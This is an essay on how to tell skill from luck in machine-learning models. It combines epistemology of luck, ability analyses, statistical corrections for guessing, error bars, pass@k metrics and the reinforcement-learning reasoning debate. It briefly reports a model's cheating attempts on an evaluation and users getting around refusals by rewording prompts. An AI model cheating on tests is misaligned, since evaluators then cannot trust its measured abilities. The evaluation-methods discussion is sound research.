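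In Pritchard's account, a belief could easily have been false if little would have to change for it to be false, even if that change is improbable. Suppose I hold a lottery ticket and believe that it will lose. The chance that I am wrong may be one in ten million, but only a few balls would have to fall differently for the ticket to win. Pritchard says that my belief could therefore easily have been false, so I don't know that the ticket will lose. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) disputes whether this approach has any advantage over one based on probability.

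If a model samples its answers and gives the right one a probability of 99.9%, an unlikely draw could still produce a wrong one on any run. The right answer isn't lucky by the more-than-half rule, but it could easily have been wrong by the standard Pritchard applies to the lottery ticket. If that disqualified a success, hardly any sampled answer would count as skilled. People who test models use the success rate instead, which seems right for this purpose.

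A harder problem for the modal account is deciding which nearby worlds are relevant. Suppose a model has memorised "36 + 59 = 95". If we hold the question fixed and vary only the random draw, the model gets the answer right almost every time. If we also vary the numbers, it may nearly always fail. Its correct answer would then count as luck if we vary the numbers, but not if we vary only the draw, and the account has no rule for choosing between these conditions. Anyone testing a model therefore has reason to state the range of conditions before deciding whether a success was luck.

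### What a model would do if it tried

Ryle, Sosa and Pritchard wrote about people. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old philosophical analysis of human ability to models. In short, they propose that a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

In the full version, Harding and Sharadin first specify what counts as doing X, including the success criterion and the kind of question. They then ask whether there is some set of background conditions, such as a prompt format and a sampling method, under which the model reliably succeeds at X across questions when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X.

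The clause about trying rules out successes that have nothing to do with the ability. Without it, we would have what Harding and Sharadin take to be the usual view among people who build and test models, that a model can do X if it reliably does X in some set of conditions. This view sensibly allows for one prompt working better than another, but it also counts successes unrelated to the ability. Suppose a user tells a model to print 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is right, but it hasn't shown that it can add. The same is true if the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question is, and the model happens to print 57.

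Trying, in this sense, requires no effort or intention. Harding and Sharadin offer a two-part behavioural test. The output should change when we change something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when we change something that doesn't, such as rewording "What is 23 + 34?" as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that prints 57 on command doesn't respond to the new number. The model that prints random numbers is likely to give a different answer when only the wording changes. A model can also try and fail. If it answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34, however we phrase the questions, it is responding to the right features, but its answers are consistently one too low.

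To test whether a model has an ability, Harding and Sharadin would ask it many questions in several set-ups and discard the outputs that don't count as attempts. They would conclude that it has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed in at least one set-up.

The same clause explains why a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around the refusals by rewording the prompt. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries, not how well it would do if it tried. They apply the same distinction to ways of improving a prompt. Worked examples help the model attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting.

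The analysis has difficulties, several of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. If refusal training were so effective that no prompt could get the model to attempt a harmful task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would seem odd to say that it can do the task. One fix is to require that some action available to the model would lead to success. The behavioural test is also less suited to some tasks, such as translation, where almost any change to the wording matters and there may be no irrelevant change to make.

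The test also cannot distinguish partial rules from column addition on two-digit sums, since both depend on the numbers, not the phrasing. Harding and Sharadin accept that one may need to look inside the model to decide what best explains its output.

Discarding outputs can also make a model look more capable than it is. A model that adds small numbers correctly might respond to large ones with nearly random numbers. Those outputs would fail the test for trying, so evaluators would discard them and the model would have a perfect record. METR faced a similar problem when it left out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any ability that a model "tries" to exercise only on a narrow range of questions. It would help if evaluators also reported how many outputs they discarded and on which questions.

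### Four sources of undeserved success

A model can give a right answer without the ability that the answer seems to show. There are at least four ways for this to happen:

- A fortunate sample. The model spreads its probability over several answers, and the random draw picks the right one.
- A guess among few options. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing about the subject will be right about a quarter of the time.
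- A memorised item. The model has met the question and its answer in training. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a published set of cause-and-effect pairs, which researchers were using to study its causal reasoning.
- A shortcut that holds throughout the test. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who seems to tell Ming vases from forgeries but is really picking out the vases in the worst condition. In the collection that he sees, those happen to be the forgeries. The horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic, is the famous real case.

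A model that succeeded through a lucky sample will eventually give a wrong answer if it is asked the same question repeatedly. Repeating the question may not expose a guess, because a program that always outputs the most probable token will repeat the same guess every time, so testers have to shuffle the options or ask other questions. A model that guesses at random will get all ten of ten four-option questions right about once in a million attempts. Testers can use statistical tests to work out how many repetitions are enough.

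Repeating a test does not rule out memorisation or shortcuts. A model that has memorised an answer can give it repeatedly, and a shortcut also works on new questions from the same source as the old ones. In both cases, more testing of the same kind shrinks the margin of error and makes the score look more trustworthy, but provides no further evidence about the ability.

An unseen question will expose a model that relies on memorised ones, and a shortcut shows up on questions where it gives the wrong answer, such as one about a chipped but genuine Ming vase. Removing part of the question can also help. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who set aside facts that a model could predict without the critical parts of the input, since the model must have been guessing.

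Whether the memorised answer was luck depends on which account we use. Ryle describes two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem. One works it out, and the other gives it by rote while thinking about cricket. Ryle calls the second boy's answer a habit, produced by drill, and contrasts it with intelligent capacities, which come from training. He doesn't call it lucky. On Sosa's account, the verdict depends on which competence is pertinent. The memorised answer is apt as an act of recall, because it manifests the competence to remember, but not as an act of addition. On Pritchard's account, the answer is lucky only if the model could easily have been asked a question whose answer it hadn't memorised.

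Harding and Sharadin call such a success coincidental and deny that it shows a general ability. They do allow for an ability tied to particular surroundings. Kevin might do well, for example, working for an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has memorised. If he had memorised every Ming vase in existence, they think it would be fair to say he can detect forgeries. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a much more extreme case of the same problem, a machine that finds all its replies in a vast table.

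For some tasks, such as naming the capital of Germany, memory is the right competence because the answer can't be calculated. Fierro and colleagues discuss a definition on which knowledge has to arise from an intellectual virtue, and suggest that one might apply it to models by checking whether the model recalled a fact or guessed it. Recall counts as skill here. Credit for a memorised answer is undeserved only when someone takes the answer as a sign of something else, such as the ability to add.

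The modal account has more trouble with shortcuts. Jennifer Lackey builds problem cases for it by taking a plain example of luck and adding details until the success could hardly have failed. In her version of the barn story, a strict local policy and the driver's own history ensure that the driver looks only where the barn is real. The driver couldn't easily have been wrong, but it still seems a coincidence that she was right. Neil Levy replied that such people are fortunate rather than lucky, and Stoutenburg argues that this reply fails.

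A shortcut that holds throughout a test has the same structure. If the nearest noun is always the subject, the model that makes each verb agree with the nearest noun will get every question right, even though grammar doesn't require that agreement. If the nearby worlds include only questions from the test, the model couldn't easily have failed, so the modal account doesn't count its success as luck. Pritchard can still deny that the success shows the right ability, but he needs his separate ability condition to do so.

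Sosa's scheme gives a clearer answer, since the success manifests competence in finding the nearest noun, not in grammar. Harding and Sharadin would test the model with a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" and, when it continued with "is", conclude that it was not tracking the subject. Ryle would probably group the model with the well-regulated clock and the circus seal, which perform correctly without applying any standard of correctness to what they do, and whose success he attributes to neither luck nor intelligence.

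A useful definition for judging models combines the two main ideas. A success is luck if it isn't due to the competence in question, or if it could easily have been a failure under slightly different conditions. Skill is a competence that holds across the relevant conditions and produces the success. By this definition, memorised answers and shortcuts can both be luck, however often they work. A model that gives the right sum from memory may be skilled at recall but only lucky at addition, so anyone who calls a success lucky has to say which competence and which conditions they mean.

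### Luck in gaining a competence

A person can be lucky to have a skill without relying on luck when they use it. A champion archer may have taken up the sport only because she happened to live next door to a great coach. She was lucky to become so good, but she hits the target now because of her skill.

A model can acquire a skill by luck. Suppose a developer trains the same network twice, starting from different random weights. One run produces a model that does column addition, and the other produces a model that has memorised the sums in its training text. The developer was lucky that one run led to the general method, but the model from that run still adds by skill, because its method works across the relevant conditions and produces its right answers.

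We reach this verdict on the modal account only if we hold the finished weights fixed. If nearby worlds include ones where training went differently, every correct sum might count as lucky. Some philosophers define luck as lack of control, which creates a similar difficulty. A model doesn't control its training, just as a child doesn't choose its teachers, so on a broad reading of that definition almost all competence would be luck.

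Some philosophers do think that the origin of an ability matters. Turman discusses Katherine Hawley's example of a baker who doesn't know how to bake a cake, but is surrounded by exactly the right ingredients and happens to be disposed to throw them together in the right way, and so reliably produces cakes. Elzinga explains that this baker lacks know-how because know-how requires a person to have gained the ability by regulating their own earlier performances, and to be disposed to keep doing so.

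Models do not clearly meet this requirement. During training, the algorithm does the regulating rather than the model, and a model that corrects itself in conversation does not store the correction in its weights. Someone who accepts Elzinga's requirement could therefore deny that a model knows how to add, even if it never gets a sum wrong.

A model's answers are not lucky just because its training happened to go well. We could test whether Hawley's baker depends on luck by putting a jar of salt beside the sugar. If the next cake is salty, the earlier successes depended on how the kitchen was arranged. If the baker leaves the salt alone and still bakes well when we change the pans and the oven, the ability is real, however strangely it arose. A model that was lucky in its training can pass the same kind of test.

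Luck in training matters more for predictions about other models than for predictions about the same model. If only one training run in ten finds a general method for addition, a model that has found it will probably handle new sums well. Its success is little evidence that the next run will find the method too, so a developer who retrains the model has to test it again.

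## How chance is ruled out

A model that knows nothing will still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. To decide whether a score is better than chance, testers assume the model guessed blindly (the null hypothesis) and calculate how often guessing would produce a score at least as high.

### Guessing on a multiple-choice test

Suppose a model gets 34 questions right out of 100, and each question has four options. A blind guesser has a 0.25 chance on each, so with n = 100 and p = 0.25:

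expected score = np = 25

standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)) = √18.75 ≈ 4.3

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically stray from the expected one, and 34 is about two standard deviations above 25. The exact chance of doing at least this well is the sum of the chances of every score from 34 to 100:

P(X ≥ 34) = Σ_{x=34}^{100} C(100, x) · 0.25^x · 0.75^(100−x) ≈ 0.03

Here C(100, x) is the number of ways to choose which x questions the guesser gets right. Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the probability is below 0.05, so at 0.03 they would conclude that the model was not just guessing. But 0.03 isn't the probability that the model guessed. If nearly all the models tested are guessers, most of those that score 34 will be guessers too.

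The calculation also assumes one model and one test. If twenty models guess independently, and each has a 0.028 chance of scoring 34 or more, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − 0.028)^20, or about 0.4. A developer who tries twenty models and reports only the best therefore has a good chance of reporting a success that was due only to luck. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% for the whole group, the best model would need to score at least 39. Researchers who search a model's components for a circuit face a similar problem.

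*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes comparing the best of several results with the expected best score of the same number of random guessers. For twenty guessers on our test, that is about 33, so a winning score of 34 is unimpressive. Yauney and Mimno applied this baseline to six models on 16 tasks, using the worked examples in the prompt that gave each model its best score. More than 20% of the results that beat ordinary chance failed to beat the stricter baseline. Another safeguard is to test the winner on fresh questions, where a lucky guesser will probably fall back to around 25.

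Selection also affects tests without fixed options. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two replies they prefer. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Real submissions showed that a company could gain this advantage even with identical versions.

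### Correcting for guesses

A score of 34% overstates what the model knows, because some of its right answers were probably guesses. The standard correction is:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting a score of 0.34 for a chance rate of 0.25 gives (0.34 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.12. On 100 questions, a model would get this result if it knew 12 answers and guessed blindly on the other 88, getting 22 right.

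The correction assumes that every wrong answer was a blind guess. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, but can't choose between the other two, will score about 50%. The formula turns this into 33%, the same result it would give for a model that can answer a third of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Test writers also often include an option that matches a common mistake. A model that makes the mistake consistently may score below 25%, which gives a negative corrected score.

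The correction doesn't remove luck from an individual result. A guesser who happens to score 34 still gets 12% after correction.

### Error bars

A model's score also depends on which questions happened to be on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. If s is the proportion of right answers, the standard error, which measures the estimate's typical distance from the true value, is:

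SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

For a score of 34 out of 100, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 25% to 43%. So the model is probably better than a guesser, but we can't say by how much.

These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that these error bars are usually much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case, when a model gets 30 out of 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 90% would get a perfect score about 4% of the time.

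Answers to questions that share a source are often not independent. Reading tests, for example, often include several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, and one that happens to have been trained on text about the subject may get them all right. Ten such questions therefore provide less evidence than ten questions on ten passages. In the extreme case, where the model always gets either all or none of a passage's questions right, each passage counts as only one observation.

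Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄))

Here s_{i,c} is the score on question i about passage c, and s̄ is the average score. For every pair of questions about the same passage, the sum adds the product of their scores' differences from the average. The product is positive when the model did better than average on both questions or worse than average on both, so the error bar widens when scores on the same passage tend to be similar. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which made the test only as precise as one with roughly 1,000 unrelated questions.

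*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the same effect with school mathematics problems built from templates, which keep a problem's structure and vary the details. A small Qwen model answered many sets of 100 problems. Its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across sets when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

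To compare two models that took the same test, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question and calculating the standard error of the average difference. Many of the same questions are usually hard for both models, so subtracting cancels some of the noise. In an invented example, one model leads by 2.5 points on a test with 5,000 questions and trails by 3.1 points on one with 164. The confidence interval for the smaller gap runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, so the lead is probably real. The interval for the larger gap includes zero, so that gap could be due to chance.

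Testers can also ask each question several times and average the results. This reduces the noise from sampling the model's answers, but not from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, a model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

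### One success or no failures

Averaging is only one way to use repeated attempts. Two other measures are common, and their names are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (pass@50). One that succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 43% chance of succeeding in all of 8 attempts (pass^8). Reporting only pass@50 can therefore make a poor model look good, while reporting only pass^8 can have the opposite effect.

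Pass@k measures whether a model can find a solution at all, which is useful when something else can recognise the solution. This suits programming, where you can run fifty attempts through a set of tests and keep the one that passes. Pass^k measures whether the model succeeds every time. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for tasks such as customer service, where right answers to other customers don't help the customer who got a wrong one.

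Neither measure can be worked out from an average score, because the average doesn't show how success is spread over the tasks. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give the example of two models that both average 50%:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every problem | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Always solves half the problems, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

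Guessing also raises pass@k. A blind guesser with four options has a pass@8 of 90%, because eight attempts usually include at least one right answer. Dragoi and colleagues found a less obvious case in a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. A model given 8,192 attempts at each problem got every one right at least once. The researchers therefore propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the attempts succeed. At τ = 0.8, for example, a problem counts only if the model gets it right in at least 80% of its attempts.

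### Does training add ability or raise the odds?

A 2025 dispute about training models to reason depended on what pass@k measures. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Scores usually rise. The model may have gained a new ability, or it may only have become more likely to give answers it could already reach.

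Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second explanation. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better when they had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and overtook them. These are the results for a 7-billion-weight model on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

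| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the model solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, a similar model solved 23 at least once before training and 19 after, all of them among the original 23.

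The original models might have reached correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked them at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. After removing AIME problems that looked easy to guess, they found that the original model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems, and the trained model to four of six. They left out a seventh problem for the original model because its solution was ambiguous. The pattern also held in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

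Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k counts too many right answers with bad reasoning as successes. In one of their examples, a problem about a rhombus, the original model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, made further mistakes and still arrived at the right answer, 480. Their own measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct.

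One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. When the researchers marked only the answers, the original model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When they marked the reasoning as well, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the original model's training data was collected.

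Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for right answers could improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. If p_c is the share of attempts with correct reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average training signal is:

for correct reasoning: (1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ

for flawed reasoning: −p_c(α − β) / σ

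As long as α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes correct reasoning more common. They accept that the condition can fail, for example when a model has a bias that happens to produce right answers, which training would then strengthen.

The reply has weaknesses. Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read by hand, so they used another language model to judge the reasoning in each one three times, and checked only some of the difficult cases themselves. The model's judgments were sometimes inconsistent. The advantage was less apparent on two easier tests and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Wen and colleagues also compared only one main pair of models. Still, their result shows that a count of right answers can't settle the dispute on a test like the AIME.

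*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that both sides are partly right. The researchers tracked individual problems while training a model with 7 billion weights. The model became able to solve some problems that it had originally failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so it could solve fewer problems overall.

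Chen and colleagues attribute this to training mostly on problems that the model can already solve. The model typically gets eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions that the model tries. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests.

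They then built a training method on this idea. It raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On the three larger tests, the gain was between zero and 0.4 points. The method avoids the usual loss, but these results are weak evidence that it lets the model solve many more problems.

Better odds on single steps may also amount to a new ability to solve whole problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution has twenty steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model will succeed about once in eight attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now regularly solve a problem that it would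 almost never have solved before.

For someone who uses the model, reliability may matter more than the answer to this question. Dragoi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems that differed systematically from the training problems. Before training, it solved 14.9% of them in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. For the best trained version, these figures were 33.6% and 23.3%. If skill requires reliability, the original model wasn't skilled at these problems, even if it could occasionally find the answers. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion weights, so the balance between gains and losses may be different in the largest commercial models.

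### What repetition cannot detect

When *τ-bench* repeats a task, it keeps the underlying request and the database the same. Runs differ only in the messages sampled from the tested model and from the language model that plays the customer. A high pass^k therefore shows that the tested model succeeds consistently on that task, but not how it does so.

A model that has memorised the answers to our 100-question test scores 100. That score rules out guessing, and the correction leaves it unchanged. The clustered standard error is zero, and pass^k is 100% for every k. A model with a shortcut that fits every question on its test, such as making each verb agree with the nearest noun, would do just as well.

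Marking a model's reasoning doesn't rule out recall from the training data. Wen and colleagues couldn't tell whether Qwen2.5-32B had worked out its solutions to the easier problems or remembered them.

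## Whether success is evidence of a particular mechanism

Once a tester has ruled out chance, something about the model must explain its score, but that could still be a memorised answer or a shortcut. People who credit models with real abilities usually think they can rule those out too. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The model succeeds on a wide range of new cases.
2. It would be very unlikely to do so without a task-relevant mechanism.
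3. So it probably has a task-relevant mechanism.

Suppose a model correctly answers 980 of 1,000 sums of two random four-digit numbers. Memorization is a poor explanation for its score, because few of the 81 million possible pairs can have appeared in its training text. But the model could have reached that score by column addition or by a large enough set of partial rules, and the score alone doesn't show which.

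### The no miracles argument

Philosophers of science call this reasoning the no miracles argument. Hilary Putnam gave it in 1975, drawing on earlier work by J. J. C. Smart. Theories about things nobody can see, such as electrons, make very accurate predictions. If those theories were nowhere near the truth, their success would be a miracle, so they are probably at least approximately true. The argument supports scientific realism, which holds that successful theories describe the world roughly as it is, including the parts we can't observe. Anti-realists can accept that the predictions are accurate without concluding that the theories are close to the truth.

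Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) extended the argument to AI systems that scientists use for prediction. They replaced "theory" with "AI system", and "approximately true" with "accurately represents what its task is about". They claim only that the new argument is as good as the old one, not that either is sound. They also point out that an anti-realist could use the comparison as a reason to reject both.

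Their main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In an international competition, its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom, while the runner-up's was 2.8. Rowbottom and colleagues argue that such accuracy would be far less likely if AlphaFold 2 systematically misrepresented proteins, for instance by using geometrically impossible shapes. That seems right, but a system could also lack an accurate representation because it tracks something that merely correlates with the right answer, and its success would then be less surprising than if it systematically misrepresented proteins.

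The argument doesn't show how a system represents its subject, or which of its parts are accurate. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier predicted the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He used Newton's law of gravitation, but also the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the sun that fits some planets but isn't even approximately true in general. Astronomers still found Neptune. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that success supports the accuracy of everything used to make a prediction, taken together, rather than the accuracy of each part. Similarly, a model's high score doesn't show that a particular component does what a researcher thinks it does.

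*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a bolder version of this argument about a network's activations. It argues that the network's success on new data would be miraculous unless its activations corresponded at least roughly to entities and laws in the training data, "and thus in the natural world". The inference from the training data to the natural world is questionable, because a network can also do well by picking up regularities that hold only in text like its training text, such as the nearest-noun rule.

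### Base rates

Even if success is rare without a particular mechanism, most successful models may still lack it. Suppose that ten models in a thousand have the mechanism. Nine of those ten succeed, and so do 99 of the other 990, or a tenth. Then only nine of the 108 successful models, about 8%, have the mechanism.

Bayes's theorem gives the general rule. Let M mean that a model has the mechanism and S that it succeeds:

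P(M | S) = P(S | M) P(M) / [P(S | M) P(M) + P(S | not-M) P(not-M)]

The three-step argument is about P(S | not-M), the chance of success without the mechanism. It leaves out P(M), the prior or base rate, which is the chance that the model has the mechanism before we learn that it succeeded. Magnus and Callender (2004) and Howson (2013) raised this objection to the original argument as applied to a single theory. Realists can't simply assume a high prior, because anti-realists don't accept it.

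Rowbottom and colleagues adopt a repair that Dawid and Hartmann published in 2018. It estimates the prior from the share of all theories in a field that succeed. Some successes come from true theories and some from false ones, so if we know how often each kind succeeds, we can work out how many theories are true. Applied to models, the formula is:

P(M) = [P(S) − P(S | not-M)] / [P(S | M) − P(S | not-M)]

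In their invented example, 90% of approximately true theories succeed, 10% of the others do, and 30% succeed overall. Using the same numbers for models with and without an accurate mechanism:

P(M) = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

P(M | S) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75

Learning that a model succeeds therefore raises the probability that it has the mechanism from 25% to 75%, even though fewer than a third of the models succeed. But we assumed the rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Rowbottom and colleagues find it natural to think that the first rate is high and the second low for many successful AI systems, but they don't estimate either rate for AlphaFold 2.

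### Severe tests

Suppose now that the test is open to shortcuts, so that a model without the mechanism passes 60% of the time instead of 10%. If the prior stays at 0.25, the result changes a great deal:

P(M | S) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33

It is easier to see why with a thousand models, of which 250 have the mechanism:

| | Without shortcuts | Open to shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
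| Models with the mechanism that pass | 225 | 225 |
| Models without it that pass | 75 | 450 |
| Share of passing models that have it | 75% | 33% |

Models with the mechanism do equally well on both tests, and the tests differ only in how many models without it pass. A severe test of a claim is one that a system would probably fail if the claim were false. Only the first test is severe for the claim that a model has the mechanism.

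A test can be difficult without being severe. A medical exam may be very hard for people, but a model can pass it without being able to diagnose anyone if the questions and answers are in its training text. Severity also depends on the claim being tested. A hundred new multiple-choice questions can be a severe test of whether a model is guessing, but a poor test of whether it uses a shortcut that works on all of them.

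A tester who overlooks the shortcut will also draw the wrong conclusion from the overall success rate. On the second test, 675 of the thousand models pass. If the tester still thinks that only 10% of models without the mechanism can pass, the formula for the prior gives 0.72 instead of 0.25, and the probability that a passing model has the mechanism comes out at 96% instead of 33%. Estimating the prior from success rates therefore increases the error when the test is easier to pass without the mechanism than the tester realises.

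Further tests help only if they could catch what the earlier ones missed. On the lax test, a pass is 1.5 times as likely with the mechanism as without it (0.9 divided by 0.6). Ten passes on independent tests of this kind would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, raising the probability of the mechanism from 25% to about 95%. But if one shortcut works on all ten tests, the last nine passes provide no further evidence of the mechanism.

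### Selection and new cases

Developers train models to succeed and discard the ones that don't, so perhaps a model's success needs no further explanation. The anti-realist philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the same point about science in 1980. Scientists drop theories that fail, so we should expect the remaining ones to succeed, whether or not they are true.

Jarrett Leplin replied in 1997 with a comparison to tennis. Wimbledon's strict selection explains why we find great players in the final, but not what makes these particular people great. To explain that, we would have to mention their technique or fitness. Rowbottom and colleagues apply the reply to AlphaFold 2. Its training explains how DeepMind came to have a good predictor, but not why the finished system predicts well now. They add that the system would perform just as impressively if it had appeared fully formed on DeepMind's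 servers.

Leplin's reply shows that some present feature of the model must explain its success, but not that this feature is a task-relevant mechanism. A complete memorised table would also be such a feature. Training also selects for whatever reduces the error, including shortcuts. This makes success without the mechanism more likely than it would be in an unselected model, at least on cases that resemble the training examples. The argument from success to mechanism therefore depends on how much the test cases differ from those examples.

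Philosophers say that a theory accommodates a fact if someone built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if not. Many think predicting a fact supports a theory more strongly than accommodating it. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) ask whether a trained network predicts or accommodates when it gives a right answer on an input it has never seen.

Researchers trained a network to recognise breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on images from two slides kept out of training. The network had a 0.98 chance of giving a random cancerous image a higher cancer score than a random healthy one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently, the chance was 0.94. Both figures are averages over five training runs.

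Pizzochero and Ratti argue that the network does well on new images because those images share patterns with the old ones, and training selected it for its response to those patterns. They therefore place a model's outputs on a scale between prediction and accommodation, and suggest that most successful ones lie well towards accommodation. On a simpler view, which they reject, all these successes are predictions, since training didn't select the network for its answers to these particular images.

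If they are right, success on new inputs is weaker evidence than it seems. But a model can accommodate in this sense without using a shortcut. When a model that learned column addition from examples adds two new numbers, it also relies on patterns from its training, and those patterns are what make its answers right. To judge the mechanism, we need to know which patterns connect the new cases to the old. Success on the second hospital's images is evidence against a shortcut that depends on the first hospital's stain, but not against one that depends on something the two hospitals have in common.

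### Which models set the base rate

To estimate the prior, we also have to choose a class of models and count how many succeed. Rowbottom and colleagues use the class of predictive AI systems in science. We could also count only published systems, most of which presumably work, or every network that anyone trained and threw away. The choice can decide the result. Keeping their rates of 0.9 and 0.1:

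| Share of the class that succeeds | Prior | Probability of the mechanism, given success |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The same model could belong to all three classes, so its score could be weak evidence of the mechanism or near proof, depending on which class we compare it with. If 95% of a class succeeded, the formula would give an impossible prior above 1, so at least one of the assumed rates would have to be wrong for that class. We would need to know how often models in each class succeed with and without the mechanism. We can't learn that from success rates alone, so we would have to establish by other means which models have the mechanism.

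Knowing how people built a model can help us choose a suitable class. *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (Kieval, 2026) contrasts networks whose design reflects knowledge of the subject with generic ones that researchers apply to any data. In Kieval's view, a well-chosen design gives some justification, though not proof, for thinking that the trained network's internal representations correspond to real structure in the subject. Accurate predictions from a generic network don't give the same justification.

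AlphaFold 2's developers built in rules of geometry that any possible protein must satisfy, and the knowledge that proteins with a common ancestor tend to fold alike. A language model has no comparable built-in rules about arithmetic or medicine, so a base rate for systems like AlphaFold 2 is a poor guide to language models. The rate for language models isn't necessarily lower, but we would need a further reason to assume it is as high.

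### Different systems, similar outputs

When different methods would give the same outputs, as with the two-digit sums, philosophers say that the outputs underdetermine the mechanism. This is a bigger problem for the claim that a model has one specific mechanism, such as the one people use, than for the claim that it has some task-relevant mechanism.

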